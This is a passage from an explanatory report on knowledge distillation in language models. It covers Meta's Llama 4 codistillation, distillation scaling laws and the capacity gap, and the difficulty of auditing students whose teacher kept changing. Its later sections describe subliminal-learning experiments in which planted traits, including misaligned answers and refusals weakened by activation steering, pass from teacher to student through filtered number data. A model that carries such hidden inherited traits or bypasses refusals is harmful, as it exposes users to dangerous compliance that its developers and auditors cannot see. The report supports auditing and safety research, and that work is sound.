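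### Llama 4 Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of nearly 2 trillion.

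Meta wrote that it codistilled Maverick from Behemoth during pretraining. This would not count as codistillation under the 2018 definition, because Anil and colleagues reserved the word for models with the same architecture. Meta also doesn't mention Maverick teaching Behemoth. The two methods have in common only that the teacher had not finished training, so the 2018 speed-ups can't be used to estimate what Meta gained.

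Meta's loss changes the balance between soft and hard targets (α in the mixed loss) during training, but the company did not publish the schedule. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, tried several schedules on a student with 1.9 billion parameters and a fully trained teacher with 9 billion. The best one raised the weight on the teacher at the start, held it steady and lowered it at the end, while the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) followed the same pattern. Another reason to start with a low weight applies when the teacher is still training, because its first predictions are hardly worth copying.

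### Why an unfinished teacher is cheaper

For each token, a forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of about six per active parameter.

| Work on one token | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
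| Training Maverick | 6 × 17 billion | 102 billion |
| Running Behemoth to get a soft target | 2 × 288 billion | 576 billion |
| Training Behemoth | 6 × 288 billion | 1,728 billion |

Running Behemoth separately to produce the targets would have taken 5.6 times as much compute per token as training Maverick. But Behemoth's own training already includes a forward pass on every token, which produces the probabilities Maverick needs. If both models train on the same text, Meta can use that pass for both and get the targets with very little extra compute.

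*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation of Meta's published figures, lists about 22 trillion training tokens and 2.38 million GPU-hours of pretraining for Maverick. Meta reported that each GPU performed 390 trillion operations per second while pretraining Behemoth. At that speed, separate Behemoth forward passes over 22 trillion tokens would take about 9 million GPU-hours, a rough estimate of the total saving. That is more than the 7.38 million GPU-hours Meta reported for pretraining Scout and Maverick together. The estimate ignores some of the computation in each pass and assumes the GPUs would run as efficiently as they did in training.

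Meta said it reused Behemoth's forward passes for most of Maverick's training data and ran Behemoth again on new data added for Maverick. It did not say how much new data there was. If it was a fifth of the total, the extra passes alone would have taken slightly more computation than training Maverick.

Targets from a teacher that is still training take less compute to produce, but they are probably worse than targets from a finished teacher. Peng and colleagues also trained students on logits saved during the teacher's pretraining. These logits improved the student, and later ones helped more, but logits from the finished teacher helped most. For a teacher as large as Behemoth, saving so much compute may be worth a small loss of quality.

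### What Meta did not disclose

Meta attributed the quality of both Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, but described only Maverick as "codistilled". Meta might have codistilled Scout too, distilled it from a later Behemoth checkpoint, or trained it on text Behemoth generated, and each method would leave different evidence.

Meta also did not say which part of Behemoth's training supplied the targets, which checkpoint handled the new data, or whether it kept the probabilities. Keeping them would have been feasible. Peng and colleagues stored the targets for 100 billion tokens in about 15 terabytes by saving probabilities for only the most likely tokens. At the same rate, 22 trillion tokens would need about 3.3 petabytes, which is large but manageable for a company that trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs. If Meta passed the probabilities straight to Maverick and discarded them,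 there may be no record of the targets.

In its announcement, Meta says that codistillation substantially improved evaluation results, but it gives no score for a Maverick trained without a teacher. Meta's record with this release is a reason not to take the claim on trust. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, reports that the company fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 for prominent benchmarks, published those versions' scores and released different versions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

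Outsiders have not been able to examine Behemoth because Meta has not released it, although its student, Maverick, has been public since April 2025. According to Williams, Meta released no language models for a year after Llama 4, until a new team's Muse Spark came out in April 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported in August that the company was again releasing a model with downloadable weights and planned more. That model was Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). There is no sign that Meta intends to release Behemoth.

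### Co-distillation during reinforcement learning

In 2026, researchers applied co-distillation to post-training. One reason was that, by the time distillation begins, specialist teachers like Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's may behave so differently from the student that their scores are hard to learn from.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, measured this difference by counting how many of their ten most probable tokens the teacher and student shared as the student wrote. They distilled one fixed teacher into several students that behaved slightly differently. Students with more overlap gained more from distillation, with a correlation of 0.89. They also found that the overlap between a specialist and its original model fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

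To remedy this, the researchers trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one on text problems and the other on problems with images. Every so often, each copy also answered problems from the other's subject, and the other copy scored its tokens. This kept the overlap above 90 per cent throughout training. At the end, the researchers merged the two copies' parameters into a single model.

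The merged model averaged 57.7 per cent across 12 tests. When the researchers trained the specialists first and then distilled one into the other, the better of the two directions averaged 56.3. The merged model also beat each specialist in its own subject by about one point. With a third copy for video, it averaged 58.1, compared with 57.0 for ordinary multi-teacher distillation. On video, however, it did slightly worse than a model trained by reinforcement learning on all the data together. The models all started from the same parameters, so these modest gains come from changing when the teaching happens.

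*CoDistill-GRPO* (Kwon, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines the two meanings of co-distillation by letting a large and a small model learn from each other. In the form of reinforcement learning it uses, a model writes a group of answers to each problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Small models often get every answer wrong, so there are no differences in reward to learn from. The method therefore adds an on-policy distillation score from the large model to the small model's reward. The large model learns at the same time from the small model's answers, because these take less compute to generate.

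| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Average on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 32.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a frozen 7B teacher | 48.3 |
| Co-distillation with a 7B model | 48.8 |
| The same, with short hints from the 7B model early on | 49.9 |

The frozen teacher was the best of several checkpoints, which makes this comparison fairer than the one in *Deep Mutual Learning*. Co-distillation without hints beat the frozen teacher by only half a point, or by about one point when the researchers doubled the weight on the teacher's scores, so the hints account for a good part of the best result. The small margin without hints fits the 2018 view that gains in quality would be small.

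The large model averaged 53.7 after learning from a weaker model's answers, compared with 57.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but each training step took 18 per cent less time. Further training on its own answers raised its average to 57.3.

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a single network as both teacher and student, as Cursor's hinted self-teacher does. The hint is feedback on an earlier answer. Here, training alternates between the two roles, so the teacher also learns to use the feedback better. Because the two roles share all their parameters, every update to the student also changes the teacher.

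### Auditing a student whose teacher kept changing

No single checkpoint of Behemoth produced all of Maverick's targets, so an auditor given the finished Behemoth would not be comparing Maverick with the exact model that taught it. Where Meta reused the forward passes from Behemoth's training, the target for each piece of text came from the version of Behemoth that existed when its training reached that text.

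The tea example shows how this can mislead the auditor. Suppose an early version of the teacher assigned much higher probabilities to "mug" and "sink" than the finished version does, and the student trained on equal numbers of targets from each version.

| | cup | mug | sink | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early teacher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Finished teacher | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
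| Student | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | – |

The student minimizes forward KL by learning the average of the two teacher versions, so it matches neither even though it has learned its targets perfectly. An auditor who had only the finished teacher would measure a KL divergence of 0.11 and might conclude that the connection was weak. In a real run the mismatch is probably smaller, because later training partly overwrites what the student learned earlier, and a teacher's predictions change less towards the end of training.

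The finished teacher may also behave differently from the versions that trained the student. If Behemoth had developed an unwanted behavior halfway through pretraining and lost it later, Maverick could have learned it, and a test of the finished Behemoth would not detect it. Behemoth could also have acquired behaviors after pretraining, since Meta describes a separate post-training process for it with fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Those behaviors could not have reached Maverick through targets computed during pretraining. If the finished models shared one, the auditor would have to look for another source, such as similar fine-tuning data.

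The method of Rawat and colleagues needs a reference checkpoint from before the distillation, which is also harder to find when teacher and student train together. Meta released both the pretrained base model and the post-trained version of Maverick, but the codistillation took place during pretraining, so it affected both. An auditor who compared them would learn about Maverick's post-training but nothing about Behemoth. The 2018 algorithm does create a suitable checkpoint at the end of the initial period without distillation, but only the developer would have it.

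If two models that taught each other share an unusual mistake, an auditor also has to work out which made it first, since either could have. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the large model learned from text the small one wrote, so the small model's phrasing might appear in the large one, which an auditor would naturally take for the source. The merged model of Gu and colleagues is even harder to trace because it combines the parameters of copies that had each been both teacher and student.

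A control student could settle where a trait came from, but it would take much more compute than with a finished teacher. The auditor would have to retrain both models with the trait removed from one of them, since a change to one model alters everything the other learns afterwards. The lower variation that Anil and colleagues found between repeated runs would help a little, because it would make a real effect of the trait easier to tell from chance differences. They measured it on a small advertising model, though, and nobody has shown the same for large language models.

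Developers could make the problem much easier by keeping the saved targets, or else a set of teacher checkpoints and a log of which version processed each batch of text. The auditor would not need every checkpoint. In the 2018 experiments, predictions up to 50 steps old worked almost as well as new ones, which suggests that neighbouring checkpoints are similar enough to substitute for each other. The auditor also would not have to rerun the teacher on trillions of tokens, since a sample of the training text from each stage would be enough to compare the student with the teacher it had at the time.

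## Controlled training runs on when a teacher helps

Meta did not report how much Maverick's teacher contributed. Researchers can measure a teacher's contribution by training the same small model with and without the teacher. Two large studies have done this for pretraining. Both found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, but they seem to disagree about which properties of the teacher matter.

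### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for distillation to 697 runs. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a collection of English web pages. The students learned from soft targets alone, on text the teachers had not trained on. The law is

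L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L_0))^(1/f)]^(−k) × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^g

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on held-out text, and L_0 is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters are positive fitted constants.

The law predicts the student's loss by adding a gap to the teacher's loss. The gap is the product of three factors. The last reflects the student's limits and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The other two grow as the teacher improves. The middle factor is small when the teacher is no better than the student would be alone, so the student ends up close to its teacher, but it approaches 1 when the teacher is far better, which leaves a wide gap. Improving the teacher therefore lowers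 the teacher's loss but widens the gap, and which effect is larger depends on the student.

The published constants give these losses for a student with 1 billion parameters:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 20 billion tokens | Student's loss after 512 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 2.16 |
| 2.4 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.22 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 2.15 |
| 1.8 | 2.26 | 2.18 |

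The last row is an extrapolation, since even the largest model in the study would only reach about 1.89 after 512 billion tokens. With 20 billion tokens, any teacher at 2.2 or below helps the student. With 512 billion, the student does so well alone that only the teacher at 2.0 improves on it, and the gain of 0.01 is within the law's typical error of up to 1 per cent.

The formula does not include the teacher's size or training data. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers of many sizes on four fixed compute budgets, and the students' losses lay on a smooth curve when plotted against their teachers' losses. By this account, a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are interchangeable if their losses are equal.

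### When distillation is worth the compute

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if two conditions hold. The teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students. The student's compute or token budget must also be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size.

If a developer would train a teacher only to produce one student, spending the whole budget on training the student directly gives a better model. The paper argues that this is expected, because otherwise an indirect method would beat minimising the loss directly. Given enough data, ordinary training also reaches the lowest loss that the student's size allows, while distillation reaches it only with the best possible teacher for that student.

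When a developer has to spend compute on both training the teacher and computing its soft targets, the best teacher is often only slightly larger than the student. An auditor looking for a small model's teacher should therefore consider the developer's other models as well as its flagship. Meta avoided most of the compute needed to run a teacher for Maverick by reusing Behemoth's forward passes.

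### The capacity gap

Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for cases where a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's KL divergence from the teacher grew in every case as the teacher improved. The student improves at first because the better targets outweigh the poorer match, but eventually its own loss rises. In students with 198 million parameters, the mismatch was worst where the teacher was most confident.

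The paper proves that this can happen in a simple mathematical model. Suppose the correct answer is a sum of many patterns, of which the teacher can represent the first m and the student only the first n. Each model has a limit on the total weight it can give to its patterns. While m is smaller than n, the student can copy every pattern the teacher adds. Once m is larger than n, a teacher at its limit has to reduce the weight on old patterns to make room for new ones. The student cannot represent the new patterns but still copies the reduced weights on the old ones, so its error rises while the teacher's falls.

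An experiment with small networks on an artificial puzzle showed the same effect. As the teacher got wider, a student of fixed width improved and then got worse. The same thing happened when the teacher's width stayed fixed but the teacher trained on more data, so the capacity gap depends on more than size.

An earlier rule did depend on size alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) that the best teacher had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They derived this from models with under 3 billion parameters and then tried it on larger ones. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 22.5 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as its teacher and 18.9 with the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger teacher itself scored 43.4 on the test, and the smaller one scored 31.6.

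However, Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning its teacher, so the larger teacher lost more of its parameters before distillation began. This may explain part of the difference. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained on the ideal amount of data for its size, so that larger teachers have lower loss.

### Weak and same-size teachers

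Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes and six amounts of training text, and paired each with a student of 1.7 billion parameters. The student trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For each pair, they tried six values of α, the weight on the teacher in the mixed loss, and reported the best result. The table shows some of the gains in average accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests over the same student trained without a teacher.

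| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student helped most, and the 8B teacher helped less than the 3.8B one. The 8B teacher helped more after 30 billion tokens of training than after 300 billion, even though its own accuracy rose from 42.7 to 46.6 per cent over that period.

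These differences are small. The student without a teacher got 40.1 per cent of answers right, so a gain of 4.3 per cent is about 1.7 percentage points, and the 1.3 per cent gain from the 0.7B teacher is about half a point. Choosing the best of six runs by their scores on the same tests also inflates the results. When Lu and Liu chose one α for all their measures, the gains from the 1.7B, 3.8B and 8B teachers trained on 300 billion tokens were 3.2, 2.8 and 2.8 per cent. The largest teacher still had no advantage, but the evidence that it was worse is much weaker.

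The same-size teacher probably helped because it had been trained on six times as much text as the student. When Lu and Liu trained the student on 300 billion tokens too, using a single α of 0.2, the gain from that teacher fell to 1.0 per cent, while the 3.8B and 8B teachers gave gains of 3.4 and 3.1 per cent.

It is more surprising that the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens could help, since it was smaller than the student and had been trained on less text. In that run α was 0.2, so the student still learned mostly from the actual text. Learning from this teacher alone lowered the student's accuracy by 4.5 per cent.

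A teacher that is weaker overall may still be better at some things. Lu and Liu measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. On FineWeb-Edu, the 0.7B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens had a perplexity of 12.5, slightly worse than the 12.2 of the 1.7B student trained without a teacher. But on text in several languages, the teacher's perplexity was 8.4 and the student's was 12.1.

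They also found that about 5 per cent of tokens were among the 8B teacher's ten most probable choices but not among those of the student trained without a teacher. Distillation improved the student's perplexity on these tokens by 30 to 40 per cent. Where only the student trained without a teacher had the correct token in its top ten, distillation made perplexity 55 to 65 per cent worse. This helps explain why a mixed loss works, since training partly on the actual text limits the damage from the teacher's mistakes.

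### Whether only the teacher's loss matters

Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's loss was the only thing about the teacher that mattered, whereas Lu and Liu call that loss a misleading measure of the teacher's quality. The two claims can be compared directly because three of Lu and Liu's teachers had almost the same loss despite very different sizes and training.

| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Student's gain on FineWeb-Edu | Student's gain on 11 other collections of text | Student's gain on 15 tests |
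|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 3.8B, 50 billion tokens | 10.3 | 3.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |

The three teachers gave nearly the same results on new text from the same source as the training data, as the scaling law predicts. Lu and Liu confirm this across all their teachers, particularly at high values of α. The teachers differed on other kinds of text, where the one trained on the most text gave the largest gain.

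Busbridge and colleagues fitted their law to the loss on C4, so most of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. In their other tests, results on standard English tasks closely followed the loss. But most of their models scored close to chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so these two tests could hardly have revealed a difference between teachers. Lu and Liu's other collections included code, mathematics and several languages, which a teacher is more likely to have learned about if it has read more.

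The two studies also seem to disagree about learning from the teacher alone, or pure distillation. Busbridge and colleagues found that the student's loss was almost the same for any weight on the teacher above one half, except when the teacher was particularly weak. Lu and Liu found pure distillation worse than a mixture in nearly every case, though the difference was tiny with a strong teacher. With the 8B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the best mixture improved perplexity on FineWeb-Edu by 4.0 per cent and pure distillation by 3.9 per cent.

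With a teacher of the same size and training as the student, the best mixture improved perplexity by 1.0 per cent and pure distillation made it 5.9 per cent worse. The gap between these two results is about 0.07 in cross-entropy, on a loss of 2.5. The same effect could therefore look nearly flat in a study that plots cross-entropy and clearly harmful in one that reports perplexity.

Lu and Liu's student, trained by pure distillation from the weakest teacher, reached a perplexity of about 20.5, close to the teacher's 21.2. This agrees with the scaling law, which predicts that a weak teacher's student will have a loss close to the teacher's.

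The studies also differ in how they split their data. Lu and Liu trained teachers and students on text from the same pool, so a teacher may have already seen some of the passages it was scoring, while Busbridge and colleagues kept the two sets separate. Both studies worked at a much smaller scale than the largest released models. Maverick was trained on 43 times the most tokens that Busbridge and colleagues used, so applying either result to it means extrapolating a long way.

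### Larger teachers in on-policy distillation

Both studies used existing text. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested students that write their own answers. They took Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained a copy of each on maths problems with reinforcement learning. They then used these copies as teachers for all five original models.

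Increasing the teacher's size helped only until the teacher was about as large as the student. The 0.5B student's best accuracy was 40.8 per cent with a 3B teacher, 39.0 with a 7B teacher and 37.7 with a 14B teacher. The 14B student, which had no teacher larger than itself, improved from 77.7 per cent with the smallest teacher to 87.3 with the largest. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. Each result is the best test-set score from a single run, so the small differences are less certain than the finding that students outscored smaller teachers.

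Bao and colleagues also report that the smaller of two teachers with equal scores teaches better. The evidence is thin because size and score rose together almost perfectly among their main teachers. The claim therefore depends on a handful of extra runs whose teachers were also trained by distillation.

In some runs the student's accuracy at maths peaked and then fell, while the score its answers received from the teacher kept rising. Training used this score to measure how close the student was to the teacher.

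### How closely students match their teachers

A student can fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, gave the student and teacher the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. On CIFAR-100, the two models chose the same label for fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even when the student also trained on artificial images.

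To find out why, Stanton and colleagues checked whether a smaller network could match its teacher on its training images. Student and teacher agreed on 79 per cent of them after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. They agreed almost perfectly only when the student started from a blend of random parameters and the teacher's trained ones. A blend with 37.5 per cent of the teacher was enough, but 25 per cent was not. Starting the student from the parameters the teacher had before training did not affect their agreement. The researchers concluded that the training procedure gets stuck in a poor solution, although a perfect one exists.

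They also trained control students from a separate teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Agreement between two models on 85 per cent of questions is therefore very weak evidence that one taught the other.

Later work found similar results in language models. Lu and Liu compared each student's ten most probable tokens with those of its teacher and of an identical model trained without a teacher. The students of the 8B teacher overlapped slightly less with the teacher than with the untaught model. So even a student trained directly on a teacher's probabilities may not match that teacher's probabilities noticeably better than it matches a similar model's. But when a student learned from the weakest teacher alone, its overlap with the teacher was 12 per cent larger than its overlap with the untaught model.

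Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, fine-tuned students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest Qwen student's maths accuracy by 10.4 per cent and the 7B student's by only 0.2 per cent. On the maths tasks, students that agreed more with their teachers did not score significantly higher, and students that scored well often gave different reasoning from their teachers. The study compared reasoning by overlap in wording, so the same argument in different words would count as different reasoning. It also trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how closely a student can copy its teacher. But the results on final answers do not depend on wording, and they fit the earlier findings on images.

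A student can also inherit a teacher's weakness without becoming more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) examined distilled image classifiers that were about 70 per cent accurate, no better than the same network trained alone. Adversarial images, altered slightly to make the teacher fail, fooled the distilled students more often than they fooled the network trained alone.

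### Why a teacher's test results cannot replace the student's

These experiments give several reasons not to accept tests of a large teacher as evidence about a small student, even if the teacher has been tested much more. A better teacher can produce a worse student, as with the two Llama 2 teachers, and a student can beat its own teacher, as in Bao and colleagues' runs with small teachers. Ramesh and colleagues compared the ranking of teachers by performance with the ranking of their students. They found a correlation of −0.01 for maths and 0.14 for following instructions, where 1 would mean the same order.

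A teacher and student with equal scores can still behave differently. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may make the same 20 mistakes or entirely different ones. A developer who found and fixed a problem in the teacher would still have to check for it in the student, and the student may have problems of its own. None of these studies measured safety behaviour, so they give no reason to assume that it transfers more faithfully than accuracy does.

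An evaluator who wants to know what the teacher changed needs to ask the same questions of three models: the teacher, the student, and the same student trained without the teacher. Each of the pretraining studies included the third model or a prediction of its loss.

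## Experiments that plant a trait in the teacher

The pretraining studies measured accuracy and loss, so they did not show whether a teacher also passes on unwanted behaviour. Researchers test this by giving the teacher a trait and then looking for it in the student. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known experiments in *Nature* in April 2026, after first posting them in 2025. Their student models acquired traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, such as lists of numbers, an effect the researchers named subliminal learning.

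### The basic experiment

Cloud and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prefer owls through its system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before each request. They had this teacher generate sequences of numbers, removed any output that referred to owls, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. They also trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, since fine-tuning on numbers could itself change how a model answers questions about animals.

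The students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Other teachers were misaligned, which here means they gave malicious or dangerous answers. Scientific American reports that students trained on these teachers' numbers also gave more such answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity.

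In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers generated by a malicious teacher, the student gave misaligned answers 29.5 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in every teacher-student combination. To make transfer between different models as likely as possible, they had each teacher write 40,000 number sequences, then chose for each student the 10,000 whose probability rose most when that student received the teacher's biased prompt instead of a neutral one. The table shows how often the students named the owl as their favourite animal.

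| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45.2 per cent of the time after learning from a malicious Qwen teacher, but at most 0.4 per cent of the time after learning from a malicious Llama or Gemma teacher.

### Why the starting weights matter

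Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same parameters. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the theorem as follows.

1. Teacher and student both start at parameters θ₀. Training on the trait moves the teacher a small distance, Δ.
2. Because the move is small, the teacher's outputs on any input change by approximately JΔ, where J holds the slope of each output with respect to each parameter.
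3. The student still gives the teacher's old outputs, so JΔ is also the difference that training has to remove. If the loss is the squared difference, the student's first gradient step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.
4. To compare the two directions, multiply the teacher's move by the student's step, parameter by parameter, and add up the results. The total is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, which cannot be negative.

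The student's first step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's move, whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher moved in the direction that reduced its own loss, so the student's step cannot increase that loss, to first order.

Suppose the models have only two parameters, and learning to prefer owls raised the teacher's first parameter by 3 and lowered its second by 1. On a prompt about numbers, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output has changed by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. To raise its own output, the student changes its parameters in proportion to their effects on the output, by 1 and 2. Its second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's. But multiplying each of the teacher's changes by the student's and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1, which is positive, so overall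 the student moves in the teacher's direction.

A student with different starting weights would have different slopes, say −1 and 1. If it also had to raise its output, it would move its parameters by −1 and 1, and the total would be 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −4. This student would move away from the teacher's parameters while learning to match the teacher's output.

The theorem does not imply that the student will acquire the trait. If the teacher's new trait leaves the outputs used for training unchanged, then JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing from them. Zhang and Chen show how much this matters with small image classifiers that sort both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student only on the teacher's logits for digits. A narrow, fully connected student made the clothing mistake 41 per cent as often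 as its teacher. Two small convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, hardly picked it up, even though they too shared their teachers' starting weights.

The owl experiment also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because the system prompt changed the teacher's behaviour but not its parameters. The student trained for many steps on sampled and filtered text instead of the teacher's exact outputs.

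### Beyond the first training step

After one step, the student's parameters have changed, so the slopes in J differ from those in the proof. Zhang and Chen therefore describe the theorem as a local result, which does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's move. In their experiments, moving the teacher further from the shared start at first improved the student, because the signal became stronger, but beyond some distance the student got worse again.

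In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the alignment throughout a training run. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit. The teacher learned to classify digits with its ten ordinary outputs. The student, which had the same starting weights as the teacher, then saw only images of random noise and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

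Over 100 repetitions, the students classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, though they had never trained on a digit or a label. At 78 per cent of steps, the student's update pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition, but the alignment was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of every update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance for ten digits, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

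In this network, a tiny bias repeated over many steps caused the transfer. The experiment used a network with two hidden layers and five passes through the data, so it does not show how long the bias would last in a large language model.

### Reproducing the effect in other models

OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments, so nobody outside the company can now repeat them on the original model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral 8B instead. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered number sequences and repeated the training with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run. They tested traits involving actors and politicians as well as animals.

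The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. The researchers do not know why it was so weak in Ministral. In one of the largest changes, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But when Qwen teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, their students named those animals less often than the control students did.

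Replacing the numbers with chess moves generally weakened the effect. The researchers expected shorter numbers to reduce transfer by leaving less room for a hidden signal, but transfer was stronger with one-digit numbers than with three-digit ones.

Some students changed in ways largely unrelated to the planted preference. After training on a biased teacher's numbers, Qwen's share of valid answers to the animal question fell from about 99 per cent to 50 per cent. Most of the invalid answers did not name an animal in the requested form. An evaluator who counted only favourite animals would miss this drop.

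### How much of the trait the student acquires

A planted trait is usually either present or absent. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) varied a trait's strength in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* by changing the teacher's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They found the direction that separates a model's average activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less, and larger multiples reduce refusals further.

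Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless requests, and a student learned from the answers. The researchers then gave teacher and student 100 harmful requests and counted how many they complied with. Control students, trained on the unaltered teacher's answers, allow for any refusals that ordinary distillation removes. The transfer ratio is

(student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

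so 0 means no transfer and 1 means that the student's compliance rose as much as its teacher's.

| Strength of the change | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Qwen2.5 ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Llama-2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
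| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Llama-2 students changed little until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, but Qwen2.5 students became less safe as soon as their teachers were noticeably less safe. Testing a Llama-2 student might therefore not show that its teacher complied with 45 per cent of harmful requests.

The exact ratios are uncertain because Konig and colleagues trained only one student at each strength. They also did not test a teacher altered in a random direction, so part of the effect could come from damage to the text rather than the missing refusals. At the highest strength, 19 per cent of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were degenerate. The answers were ordinary prose, and the researchers removed only repetitive or failed ones, so the students may have learned from a visibly more compliant tone.

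### How a preference can pass through numbers

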